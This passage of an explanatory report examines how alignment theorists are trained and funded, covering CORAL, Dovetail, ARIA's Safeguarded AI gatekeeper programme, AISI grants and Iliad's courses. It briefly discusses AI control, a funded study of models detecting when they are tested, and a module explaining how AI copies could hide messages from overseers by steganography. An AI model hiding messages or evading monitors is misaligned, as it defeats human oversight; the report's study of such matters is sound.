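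CORAL also studies how a learner can save data and computing time when complicated patterns in the world consist of simpler ones, which might help explain why deep learning works so well. The group also investigates how an agent should reason about its own reasoning, including logical uncertainty, which Garrabrant and colleagues studied at MIRI. A beginner must therefore learn a good deal of standard learning theory before reaching Kosoy's own ideas. To help beginners, Kosoy published a reading list in 2023 and a series of video lectures in 2024.

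### Jobs, a prize and summer projects

Kosoy began recruiting in 2022 through ALTER, an Israeli non-profit that works mainly on AI policy, where Kosoy directs AI research. In March Kosoy advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism to other researchers, and in April for a mathematician to work on the agenda.

That September ALTER offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by 1 October 2023. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and judges would score each out of 16. Winning the main prize required at least 12 points. Kosoy mainly wanted to find people to hire, and winners who wanted a research job would be considered for one but not guaranteed one.

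Contestants could ask technical questions, and Kosoy expected to comment on well-written proposals, but ALTER promised no guidance or mentoring. Kosoy saw this as an advantage, since it would reveal who could work with little help. The contest makes sense as a hiring test but offers almost nothing as training, because contestants had to support themselves for up to a year and anyone good enough to win had probably trained elsewhere. No winner is mentioned in the titles of Kosoy's posts up to June 2025, so it isn't clear whether ALTER ever paid the prize.

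Kosoy then turned to mentoring. Kosoy advertised an agent-foundations track at MATS, which took applications in autumn 2023, and mentored for PIBBSS's summer fellowship in 2026. The advertisement for the fellowship asked for experience proving original theorems, and Kosoy expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Fellows would choose from a list of projects and could work alone or in a group.

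These projects were about as difficult as five that Kosoy's MATS scholars had already finished. A typical fellow would write the most detailed or rigorous account yet of an idea from the agenda, and perhaps prove some basic results that later work would need. This is a sensible size for a summer project. Even if the fellow proves nothing new, other people can use the write-up.

CORAL has found it harder to keep people. In an undated appeal on Manifund, Kosoy asked for money to hire and train a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing. The team was then just Kosoy and Appel, and Appel had been answering newcomers' questions about the agenda since at least 2022. So the job advertisements, the prize and the MATS projects had not yet brought in anyone who stayed on the team, although some of the people involved may have continued the work elsewhere.

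Things may have improved since. ALTER (2025) reported that Kosoy was making progress "with several others", and in 2026 the charity referred to a research team. That year Kosoy also offered exceptional PIBBSS fellows the chance of a paid fellowship at CORAL after the summer, if funding allowed.

CORAL's senior research has a clearer record. Between May 2024 and June 2025, Kosoy announced three papers, one each on infra-Bayesian bandits (problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs), decision-making and online learning. All three are close to established topics in learning theory, so academic experts can judge them without first accepting a philosophy of alignment.

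Kosoy is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, and describes the doctoral research and the work at CORAL as the same. The founder of one of the field's most ambitious agendas thus relies on a university for some of what the field doesn't provide. CORAL doesn't give its trainees a degree, but they could follow the same route if they found a supervisor in learning theory.

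### One leader and one grant

The marks below are for a newcomer joining each group in 2026, and leave out extensions that nobody promised.

| Condition | Dovetail | Mark | CORAL | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure years | Ten weeks, with an extension if funds allow | Absent | A summer through PIBBSS, with a later post for exceptional fellows if funds allow | Absent |
| Close supervision | Two leaders, individual check-ins and two to five meetings a week | Partly restored | Kosoy as mentor, with no stated number of hours | Partly restored |
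| Taught foundations | A wiki, explainers and group reading, but onboarding takes most of the term | Partly restored | A reading list and video lectures, for people already trained in mathematics | Partly restored |
| Problems of suitable size | Written problems, some with a finished theorem to extend | Restored | A project list modelled on work that earlier scholars finished | Restored |
| Expert checking | The leaders, other fellows and readers online | Partly restored | Kosoy and readers online | Partly restored |
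| Peers | Four to six fellows, mostly online | Partly restored | A small team and other summer fellows | Partly restored |
| Credential with a next post | No degree or assured post | Absent | No degree or assured post | Absent |

Dovetail gets only a middle mark for supervision, even though it meets its fellows often. A doctoral supervisor has normally completed several research projects like the student's, and by his own assessment in early 2025, Altair had not completed one. Harwood's doctorate helps, though it was on feedback in quantum mechanics. Kosoy has the research record but less time to supervise, with a doctorate to finish and a team to run.

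Each group can offer suitable problems because it works on a single agenda. Altair and Kosoy each know which results exist, which gaps are small and what a partial answer would be worth, and newcomers can build on one another's explanations. But the leader who assigns the problems also chose the definitions behind them. A fellow who has studied the agenda for only six weeks is poorly placed to argue that the whole approach is mistaken, and may need the leader's approval to stay.

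If the leader gives up or falls ill, the newcomer's training may end as well. A doctoral student in number theory whose supervisor leaves can usually find another number theorist, but few people besides Appel could take over a student halfway through a project on infra-Bayesianism. Dovetail's fellows face less of this risk because the group now has two leaders and they mostly learn standard mathematics they could use elsewhere.

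Funding is a more immediate risk for Dovetail. One funder required its 2026 fellows to live in the UK and finish by August, whether or not they were close to a result. CORAL spreads this risk across more funders. In the year before its appeal, it spent about $400,000 from ARIA, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes. Some of these grants went to Kosoy personally rather than to the group, and the five sources together were not enough to pay for a third researcher.

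By mid-2026 CORAL's funding was more secure than Dovetail's. ALTER (2026) expected grants from British government bodies and Open Philanthropy to cover Kosoy's salary and the research team until about the end of 2027, which is good by the standards of the field. But if someone joined CORAL after the 2026 summer fellowship and needed three years to become an independent researcher, the money would run out less than halfway through their training.

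## Government money for mathematicians: ARIA's Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2027

ARIA's grants to Dovetail and CORAL were small next to its main effort in this area, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It costs about £17 million a year on average, well over twice what MIRI spent in any year from 2019 to 2023. Only a small part of the money pays for theory, however.

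ARIA copies the American defence research agency DARPA, which hires technical experts for a few years each and lets them choose, steer and cancel projects. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), its programme directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed Safeguarded AI and directed it until spring 2026.

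### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple wanted AI systems to come with numerical safety guarantees. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) compares these to the guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. An AI "gatekeeper" would check other AI systems before they could act. It would need a world model, a specification and a proof.

For an AI system that runs part of an electricity grid, the world model would describe mathematically how demand, weather and equipment behave, and what the system can observe and do. The specification would state which outcomes count as harmful and how likely they may be, for example that the chance of a major blackout in a year must stay below one in 10,000. The proof would show that the system meets this limit if the world behaves as the model describes. A simpler backup controller would be able to take over from any state the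 main system could soon reach and keep the grid safe.

The gatekeeper would check only the AI system's actions, so nobody would have to know its goals. This makes the plan quite different from agent foundations. The world model becomes the difficult part, because if it leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the grid can still fail even when the proof is correct.

Dalrymple's answer was to describe the world with a class of models and require the limit on harm to hold for every one of them. This helps when engineers are unsure of a number, such as how often a transformer breaks down, but not when every model omits the same danger. Dalrymple's most ambitious aim was to combine models of all the processes that humanity's safety depends on, which would make omissions very hard to rule out.

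ARIA divided the original programme into three technical areas. The first, TA1, would produce the modelling languages and the software for using them. The second would train AI systems to write models and find proofs, and the third would test the result in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA began with TA1.1, the theory part of TA1, because most of the plan depended on theorists making progress there.

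### A certificate for a water tank

The gatekeeper would rely on certificates, which are easily checked mathematical objects that prove a system meets a requirement. For example, an AI system might control the water level in a tank. Each minute the level falls by 1 cm with probability 0.6 and rises by 1 cm with probability 0.4. It starts 2 cm above normal, and the tank overflows at 10 cm above normal. Engineers want to know the probability that the tank ever overflows.

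They could simulate the tank many times, but every simulation has to stop at some point. A certificate covers all future minutes at once. It gives each level x a value:

V(x) = 1.5^(x − 10)

This value works like the price of a ticket that the holder can cash for £1 when the tank overflows. At 10 cm the ticket is worth 1.5⁰, or £1. At the starting level it is worth 1.5⁻⁸, about 3.9p. When the level rises by 1 cm the price is multiplied by 1.5, and when it falls by 1 cm the price is divided by 1.5, so the average price a minute later is:

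0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) / 1.5 = 0.6 × V(x) + 0.4 × V(x) = V(x)

The average price therefore never changes. Somebody who buys a ticket for 3.9p, and cashes it if the tank overflows, has 3.9p on average after an hour or a year. A ticket is never worth less than zero, so if the tank overflowed in more than 3.9% of cases, the £1 payments alone would push the average above 3.9p. So the chance of an overflow is at most 3.9%.

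A checker only has to confirm three facts: V is never negative, it is at least 1 wherever the system has failed, and it never rises on average from one step to the next. Mathematicians call a quantity with the last property a supermartingale. The resulting limit on the chance of failure may be higher than the true chance. If the controller permanently closed the valves whenever the level returned to normal, the true chance of an overflow would be about 2.2%, and the certificate would still be valid.

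Now suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a rise is between 0.35 and 0.45. The old certificate fails the check, because at 0.45 the average price goes up by about 4% a minute. Replacing 1.5 with 11/9 gives a certificate that passes for every probability in the range, but raises the limit on overflows to 20%. An uncertainty of five percentage points either way has made the guarantee five times weaker, which is why so much of the programme depends on good world models.

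A realistic system may have hundreds of changing quantities and a neural network in control, and nobody could guess a suitable V for it. *Safeguarded AI*, in which Ammann sets out the programme's revised plan, proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate. AI does the difficult search for a certificate, which a small, trusted program then checks. If the certificate fails, the checker returns a case that breaks it, which the AI can use in its next attempt. An unreliable AI system could safely do this job, since a bad certificate would not pass.

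### The terms for theorists

ARIA opened the theory call on 11 April 2024 and gave applicants nearly seven weeks to apply. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024). Universities, companies, charities and individuals could all apply. ARIA said it was keen to support early-career researchers as project leaders, and to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time so they could concentrate on the research.

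Each applicant had to choose a problem that might prove critical to the whole plan, define success with formal criteria that a proof-checking program could in principle handle, explain where earlier work fell short, and compare two or three ways of solving the problem. ARIA also asked how the project would differ from what the applicant would have done anyway. Applicants had to do this work before they received any money, whereas a doctoral student does much of it during the first year with a supervisor's help.

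First-phase funding ran only until September 2025. ARIA expected to sign contracts within eight weeks of announcing its decisions on 10 July 2024, so the first teams could count on about a year. It estimated £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, and planned to decide in March 2025 whether to go ahead. The existing teams would then have to submit new proposals, and ARIA would also invite new applicants.

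ARIA funded more projects than it had expected. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22. If they all shared the first year's budget of £3.5 million, they received an average of at most £159,000 each. After a university's overheads, that is probably enough for one or two researchers for a year. The same budget would have paid the minimum stipends of about 45 British doctoral students for three and a half years, not counting fees.

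### Who the money pays

The 22 projects have 25 named leaders. Universities host 16, including three at Oxford and two at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. Small organisations host four more: ALTER, Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification and the company Hashberg. The last two projects are led by David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, who are listed as independent researchers.

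Vanessa Kosoy of CORAL led a project on the learning-theoretic agenda, and Fernando Rosas, a former PIBBSS affiliate, leads one on world models. Most of the other project leads came from established academic fields. Nicola Gambino at Manchester and Sam Staton at Oxford work with category theory. Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham work on certificates and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

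ARIA does not appear to have published how many doctoral students or postdocs the projects employ, or for how long. They probably employ few doctoral students, because a one-year award covers only part of a doctorate and the university or another funder would have to pay for the rest. An award could pay an existing student for a year, extend a postdoc's contract or free a professor from teaching.

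In the second half of 2026, ARIA marked 15 of the projects as active and seven as closed. It gives no reasons, but the closed projects probably finished their first phase and either did not apply again or were not selected. Three of the six projects outside universities had closed, compared with four of the 16 inside them. The numbers are too small to show a bias towards universities, but people without a university post have less support when a project ends.

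ARIA also lists Kosoy, Giacobbe and Staton among the leaders of its opportunity seeds, which are separate grants. Kosoy's seed was active after the TA1.1 project closed. Multiple grants are a sensible way for one person to stay funded, but they also suggest that ARIA was drawing on a fairly small group of people.

### A dissertation with 22 teams behind it

ARIA asked the teams to work towards a single "dissertation-length" document defining languages for writing world models, specifications, neural-network controllers and certificates. ARIA planned to choose one researcher as lead author at the end of the first phase and to receive the document in the second.

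Engineers and scientists have many modelling languages, but they don't combine easily. In the grid example, a physicist would describe the current with differential equations, a statistician would describe demand as a random process, and a programmer would describe the control software as a list of discrete steps. A proof about the whole grid needs a single framework that includes all three and defines exactly what happens where the parts meet, such as when a random surge in demand causes the software to open a switch.

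The languages also had to combine events whose odds engineers know, such as a component failing once in 1,000 days, with events for which they know only the possible outcomes, such as a competitor's choices. ARIA suggested doing this with sets of probability distributions, as CORAL does.

ARIA also required that a small change, such as replacing one transformer in a power grid, should not mean proving the whole grid safe again. It therefore wanted a form of version control, the method programmers use to track and merge edits, that would also work for models and proofs. The languages also had to handle neural networks with about 100 million parameters without treating them as black boxes.

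ARIA compared its best case to the relational model, which the computer scientist Edgar Codd published in 1970 and which became the basis of most business databases. Codd's theory was useful because programmers could build on it without being mathematicians. A long document that only category theorists can read would not meet that standard. ARIA seems to have foreseen this, since its call also invited applications from people who make videos, tutorials and other teaching materials. None of the 22 project titles is obviously about teaching, although some teams may produce such materials alongside their research.

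No team had to understand everything on ARIA's list. Specialists in one kind of model often don't know the concepts used in another, and ARIA considered this gap part of the problem. It required the teams to meet every quarter and spend a good deal of time looking for ways to make their work compatible. If a team's question turned out to be badly posed, it could change direction after talking to Dalrymple and probably to other teams.

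ARIA planned to survey the teams confidentially about one another twice a year. It wanted to know who used whose results, how well people collaborated and whether outsiders were interested. The aim was to approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member contributes to a group. It is the average of what the member adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join. A team whose result completed three other teams' proofs would score highly even if the result looked minor alone.

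This gives theorists good reason to be useful to others, and it tests definitions in practice, because a team that tries to build on a bad definition will soon notice. It suits people who already have something to offer. A trainee who spent the first six months mainly learning from the other teams, as a trainee should, would add little by this measure.

### What the theorists produced

The shared document was still a goal in May 2026, when Ammann wrote that the programme aimed to deliver a reference definition of the languages and a library of results on combining models. The original schedule called for delivery by September, but ARIA does not appear to have published the document by December 2026.

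Individual results are easier to find. Ammann's reading list includes *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) by Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate TA1.1 projects. A Lyapunov function shows that a system is stable by assigning it a quantity, rather like energy, that keeps falling until the system settles. Engineers have used these functions for more than a century, but finding one for a large system is hard, so they would like to build it from functions for the system's parts.

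Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to do this. Suppose two tanks are connected, and each tank's distance from its normal level is at most half its own distance an hour earlier plus a fifth of the other tank's. If both levels are within 10 cm of normal, then an hour later both are within 5 + 2 = 7 cm. Each result depends on an assumption about the other tank, but only about the hour before, so the argument isn't circular. The limit shrinks by 30% every hour, so both levels return to normal. Two teams could certify their own tanks separately and combine the results, and a team that replaced its tank would have to redo only its own part.

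The paper is the kind of collaboration ARIA wanted, since its authors lead different projects and the subject is central to the shared task. But they work in the same small branch of category theory, so they might have written it even without the quarterly meetings.

Rosas co-wrote *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), which found that neural networks store separate beliefs about separate parts of their world. Rosas's TA1.1 project also concerns how to build world models from parts, but the paper is about what networks learn, not about a language in which people can write models. Shai and Riechers's organisation was central to the paper, and it is unclear how much ARIA's money contributed.

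Giacobbe co-wrote another paper on Ammann's list, *Neural model checking* (2024). It appeared at NeurIPS in December 2024, five months after ARIA announced its first decisions, so most of the work probably predates the announcement. The first of Kosoy's three recent papers on infra-Bayesianism, from May 2024, also predates it. ARIA chose people who were already producing results of this kind, so judging what the money added would require knowing what they would have produced without it.

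These papers show that the theorists are active and that some of their work fits together, but the list is short for 22 projects. Theory takes a long time to publish, and a reading list is not a full record, so the count may understate what the teams have done. The shared document will be better evidence, because ARIA asked for it in advance and other teams are supposed to use it.

### The change of course

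ARIA had intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part of the plan. It paid up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. Shortly before applications closed in late 2025, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could stop, and they did.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The AI models of the previous year had all been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. He thought commercial AI models would soon be able to write mathematical models and find proofs without a dedicated team to train them. ARIA moved the £18 million to TA1 and widened its purpose from controlling physical systems to a general set of tools for mathematical assurance that also covered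 software and computer hardware.

According to updates on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then cancelled a second round of funding for applications such as energy grids and supply chains and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. A gatekeeper is of limited use if anyone can get a similar model without one, and the gatekeeper plan had assumed that companies might keep dangerous AI models from open release. ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong.

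Cybersecurity also gives quicker results. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires. About a decade earlier, a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attack, even in a helicopter with people on board. Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in early 2026.

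Dalrymple moved to an advisory role that spring, after almost three years in charge. Nora Ammann, the co-founder of PIBBSS, who had helped run Safeguarded AI from the beginning, replaced him. In May 2026 she published the revised plan, which gives a second reason for the change: governments had become less likely to agree in time on rules requiring gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, mainly by helping people produce verified software quickly.

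The theorists fared better from this than almost anyone else in the programme, since ARIA said that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. ARIA responded to faster AI progress by cancelling its machine-learning phase and keeping the theory, whereas MIRI had closed its theory team. The reasoning for keeping the theory is persuasive but limited. If AI systems become good at finding proofs, people will need exact ways to state what the AI should prove, and nobody expects a commercial laboratory to produce a common language for this by default.

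But little of the extra money seems to have been for new theorists. The £18 million went to tooling as a whole, which also includes databases, proof-checking software and ways for people to review what AI agents produce. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all of TA1's funds. In December 2026 the only open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was for cybersecurity teams working in eight-week cycles, and ARIA had archived the theory call.

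Cybersecurity may also need less of the theorists' work at first. A firewall is software that runs in discrete steps, and existing methods can already verify programs like it. The TA1.1 teams are trying to handle continuous, random and partly unknown systems as well. Ammann still wants to extend verification to such systems, moving from software to chips, power systems and scientific models. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, so much of the theory may not be used until after the funding has stopped.

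In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported Dalrymple's view that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure to deploy it. He thought the next best option was to control AI systems and limit the damage they could do. This view was surprising from someone then directing a £59 million programme on guarantees, but it fits the move towards nearer-term uses.

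ARIA regards short terms and sudden changes as a strength. Its directors have a fixed time to show progress, so they have a reason to drop what isn't working, and the researchers they fund work in a closely managed programme instead of independently over long periods. This was a good way to manage the £18 million, which might otherwise have gone to a project that commercial models soon overtook. But it is a poor basis for training, because students need to know that they will still have a supervisor and a salary for their thesis work in year three, even if a new director has other priorities.

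### The Alignment Project's larger grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the other British government body with a large fund for alignment, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025. Governments, charities and AI companies contribute to it. The first round provides more than £27 million for over 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. That is about £450,000 each, nearly three times the TA1.1 average for one year. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more applications and funded 60.

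The grants are still short. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends six to 24 months, or four to six months if AISI pays for the project directly. One applicant asked whether a grant could cover a doctoral scholarship that outlasted the project. AISI replied that a grant could pay students for work on the project but was not meant to cover a full four-year PhD.

Other rules favour people who are already trained. The grants don't cover training and development, because AISI expects teams to have the skills they need. The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation, which most doctoral students don't have. Independent researchers can apply, and AISI may find them a host, but applicants without evidence of successful work in the field are less likely to get a grant. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement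 ends, which could leave a student or postdoc on the project without pay.

AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spends about three weeks helping to improve the proposal and then typically has a monthly call with the team. A sponsor could be very useful to an economics professor who is new to alignment, because the professor already knows how to do research and mainly needs advice on which questions matter, but a beginner would need far more guidance.

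The share of the money that goes to theory is hard to establish. TA1.1 pays only for theory, while AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* are arranged roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Of the 11 areas listed in Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, the first five are theoretical: information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. AISI does not appear to have published what share of the grants each area received.

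The known grants fund both theoretical and experimental work. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a grant to Professor Ben Van Roy for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are studying which rules and incentives could keep AI systems safe without making them much less useful. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports a grant for experimental work on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. It pays five full-time researchers for two years, which is more than most theory groups in this field have ever had.

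From the start, a core theme of AISI's fund was getting more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so (Geoffrey Irving, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, 2025). This meant recruiting people whom universities had already trained. AISI said in 2026 that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

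### Recruiting mathematicians or training them

There is a good argument for paying for experts' time, as both programmes do. Training a mathematician takes many years, while an established one can start on a well-posed problem within weeks. Established mathematicians can also supervise students, and alignment theory has too few supervisors. If ten professors stay in the field because of TA1.1, each could take on several students over the next decade. This could do more for training than 45 stipends would have, since the recipients would also have needed supervisors.

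The argument depends on the professors staying in the field after their grants end. A category theorist who accepts one year of ARIA's money can describe existing research as safety research, then return to the old subject when the money stops. ARIA tried to prevent this by asking applicants how their projects differed from their usual plans, but it couldn't make them stay afterwards. The best test will be how many TA1.1 leaders are supervising theses on these questions in 2028 or 2029.

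Even the professors who stay may not train alignment theorists in the usual sense. Their students would learn to model systems and prove things about them, which is also useful for agent foundations. But they might never study how to define an agent's goals, because the gatekeeper plan was meant to make that unnecessary.

The marks below are for a newcomer hired by a TA1.1 team, not for the established researchers who lead the teams. Some of the marks follow from ARIA's terms. Others depend on the host, so a newcomer gets more at a large university than with an independent researcher.

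| Condition | What TA1.1 provides for a newcomer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Secure years | About a year at first, then a new application | Partly restored |
| Close supervision | A team leader, usually an experienced academic, but no required hours | Partly restored |
| Taught foundations | No courses, though ARIA invited proposals for teaching materials | Absent |
| Problems of suitable size | A problem with formal success criteria and known earlier work | Restored |
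| Expert checking | The leader, other teams that use the results, and referees for some papers | Partly restored |
| Peers | Up to 22 teams on one shared task, but in different places and meeting quarterly | Partly restored |
| Credential with a next post | A university research job for some, but no degree | Partly restored |

A researcher who joined at the start and stayed until the end of 2027 would have been paid for a little over three years, about the length of a short British doctorate, but would have been promised only the first year's pay. A student who began a doctorate with a TA1.1 leader in October 2026 will be only 15 months into it when the programme ends, and will need other funding for the remaining two years or more.

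## Iliad's courses, fellowships and journal, 2024 to 2026

ARIA mostly paid people who already knew how to do research. Iliad, a project of PrincInt (formerly PIBBSS), is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It has tried to provide several parts of a graduate school that newcomers lack: a taught course, mentored research, conferences and a journal. Iliad held its first conference in 2024 and started most of the rest in 2026. Newcomers apply to each part separately, and none lasts longer than 14 weeks.

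### Twenty subjects in twenty days

The Iliad Intensive began in April 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for researchers. Students attend from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, for four weeks. Iliad counts about 6.5 hours of each day as learning. Each day covers one subject through some mix of lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding. The 20 subjects include reinforcement learning, the inner workings of neural networks, agent foundations and the limits of safety guarantees.

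The Intensive takes about 130 hours, which is about as much work as one American graduate course. A graduate course typically has about 45 hours of classes in a semester and expects another 90 hours of private study, or 135 hours in total. A first-year doctoral student in mathematics might take six such courses.

A graduate course also spends all its hours on one subject, while the Intensive's single day on agent foundations covers logical induction, several decision theories, the obstacles to safe self-modification and more. In a day, students can find out what the main ideas are and which ones they want to study properly, but they can't learn any of them well enough to extend it.

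The one-day module on steganography, or hiding messages in innocent-looking text, teaches a useful piece of mathematics. An AI system might use steganography to get past its overseers. Suppose one copy of a system sends another copy one of 1,024 equally likely messages, and overseers who read the text must learn nothing about which message it is. The copies need a secret key with at least 1,024 possible values. With only 512 keys, each key would decode the text into at most one message, so an overseer who knew the method could rule out at least half of the messages. In general, the key must contain at least as much randomness as the message.

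Iliad chose 16 students from 40 applicants for the April course and gave each $5,000 towards travel and housing. It mainly looks for mathematical ability, usually shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The standard was not very high at first. One enquirer had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and was teaching themselves linear algebra and real analysis. Iliad told them they would probably have got in.

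Iliad scheduled five more Intensives for 2026, in London and Berkeley, including a three-week version in August. Six courses of 16 people would reach 96 people in a year, and Iliad said it might admit 30 or more at a time. Few other programmes for alignment theorists have been able to admit that many beginners.

Most of the April students liked the course and would recommend it, but Iliad reported that the teaching sometimes fell below the standard it wanted and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics. Uneven teaching is hard to avoid when about 20 people contribute to a four-week course. Iliad does not appear to have published any measure of what the students could do by the end, so the evidence is more about whether they enjoyed the course than about what they learned.

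*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026), released in May, contains lecture notes, coding problems and exercises with solutions. Readers soon disputed its claim that any agent which reliably avoids exploitation must act as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent. In the usual argument for this claim, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay £1 for each swap to something they prefer. If they start with A, they will pay to get C, then B, then A again, and be £3 poorer.

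One reader objected that the claim was too strong, because a person may be unable to rank two jobs even after one employer offers a slightly higher salary. No utility function allows this, but the person can avoid a foolish series of swaps by never accepting a job worse than one they have already given up. Another commenter accepted the point but replied that most tasks people want done have a clear ranking of outcomes, such as preferring more profit to less.

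This correction was useful because a student who only heard the claim in a lecture might have built on it for months. The materials have also helped people outside the course. According to a comment on Iliad's post, Dovetail's newest fellows had them as recommended reading and liked them, and this reading may shorten their onboarding.

### From a residency to fellowships

Before the Intensive, Iliad and PIBBSS ran a six-week research residency at LISA, from 5 January to 13 February 2026. PIBBSS offered $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, mainly to doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each resident would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support for each project.

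A proposal is a sensible goal for a six-week residency, since even a well-trained mathematician needs much of that time to learn what alignment researchers have already tried. But most of the research then depends on a later grant that the resident may not get. The call for applicants described the available funding as vast, although AISI, one of the four funders it named, rejected most first-round applications.

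The call also listed 35 possible research directions and starred 20 that were more developed, some of which had existing teams that a resident might join. Most of the agent foundations topics, including embedded agency, rational beliefs and how an agent can safely delegate to a successor, had no star. Residents who chose those topics had more freedom, but they also had to do more to find a manageable problem, which is the hardest part for beginners.

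Iliad treated the residency as a pilot and replaced it with two programmes, the Intensive for teaching and a fellowship for research. The first fellowship was due to run from June to August 2026, in collaboration with PrincInt. Fellows would normally have a doctorate or be working on one, but Iliad did not require it. According to Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026), fellows in the next cohort, from 7 September to 4 December, would get $6,000 a month for travel and housing. PIBBSS first paid its affiliates slightly less per month, but for twice as long.

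The fellowship gives people more time to produce results than the residency did, though its stated output is similar. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship*, that output is a research proposal, and fellows get help finding six to 24 months of further funding.

It is too early to judge the results. Iliad does not appear to have published a list of the fellowship's mentors, the fellows' papers or their next jobs. The autumn cohort finished only on 4 December, so its papers may not be out yet. In September Iliad was still recruiting someone to track fellows' progress, coordinate their mentors and evaluate the programme, according to another listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

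The residency's record is almost as thin. Dan MacKinlay, who appears to have been one of its residents, is now a managing editor of Iliad's journal. But MacKinlay had already been a research scientist at an Australian national laboratory, so this is weak evidence of what the residency would do for a beginner.

### More places instead of longer ones

In August 2026 Iliad added three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11, 14 and 14 weeks respectively (Iliad, 2026). It argued that "Timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon, so the field should bring people in as early as possible. It also cited the number and quality of its applicants. MIRI had closed its theory team two years earlier because of a similar forecast.

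Iliad could have used the money to keep fewer people for longer. A year at $6,000 a month costs $72,000, the same as four three-month places. If each newcomer spends six weeks on onboarding, as at Dovetail, four fellows have about 28 weeks of research time in total, while one person paid for the year has 46. But the four short places let more people find out whether they are good at this kind of work, and help Iliad decide whom to recommend for a longer grant.

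Each of the new fellowship cohorts was due to start within four days of the end of an Intensive. A student could, for example, finish the course in London on 27 November and begin a fellowship there on 1 December. Fellows who have already taken the Intensive should need less onboarding.

Iliad had said that excellent work in the Intensive could lead to a fellowship, but applications for each new fellowship cohort closed one or two weeks before the preceding Intensive began. Unless Iliad made exceptions, it could not consider students' performance in that Intensive when deciding whether to admit them to that cohort. Universities avoid this problem by admitting students once and then reviewing their progress while they are enrolled.

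### Ten days of conferences a year

Iliad's conferences give isolated theorists a chance to meet. About 120 people attended the first, in Berkeley in 2024, and could propose and lead their own sessions. The announced speakers included Garrabrant, Kosoy, Shai and Rosas. Iliad planned the third conference for August 2026, with 150 to 200 people. Tickets were free, and Iliad offered help with travel costs to people who needed it.

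A smaller series covers only agent foundations. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for its third meeting, planned for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon from 2 to 6 March 2026. The topics included decision theory, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality (the best an agent can do with limited computing power). Beginners may find this meeting more useful than the larger event because they can talk to everyone there in five days.

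Someone who attends both meetings gets ten days a year with other theorists. They might find a collaborator or learn that someone has already solved their problem, but nobody will be around in the following months to notice if they get stuck. The London office is better for this kind of help. Iliad planned for its fellows to work in the same building as the September and November 2026 Intensives and to let them drop in on the lectures. This resembles a mathematics department, where new students can ask people slightly ahead of them for help, except that everyone at Iliad is due to leave within 14 weeks.

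### Paying people to check proofs

Iliad also began reviewing papers from its conferences. The first proceedings contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear, though Iliad (2025) thought the process should take two months at most. Iliad randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This is a serious weakness in alignment, where someone competent to review work on one agenda may know almost nothing about another.

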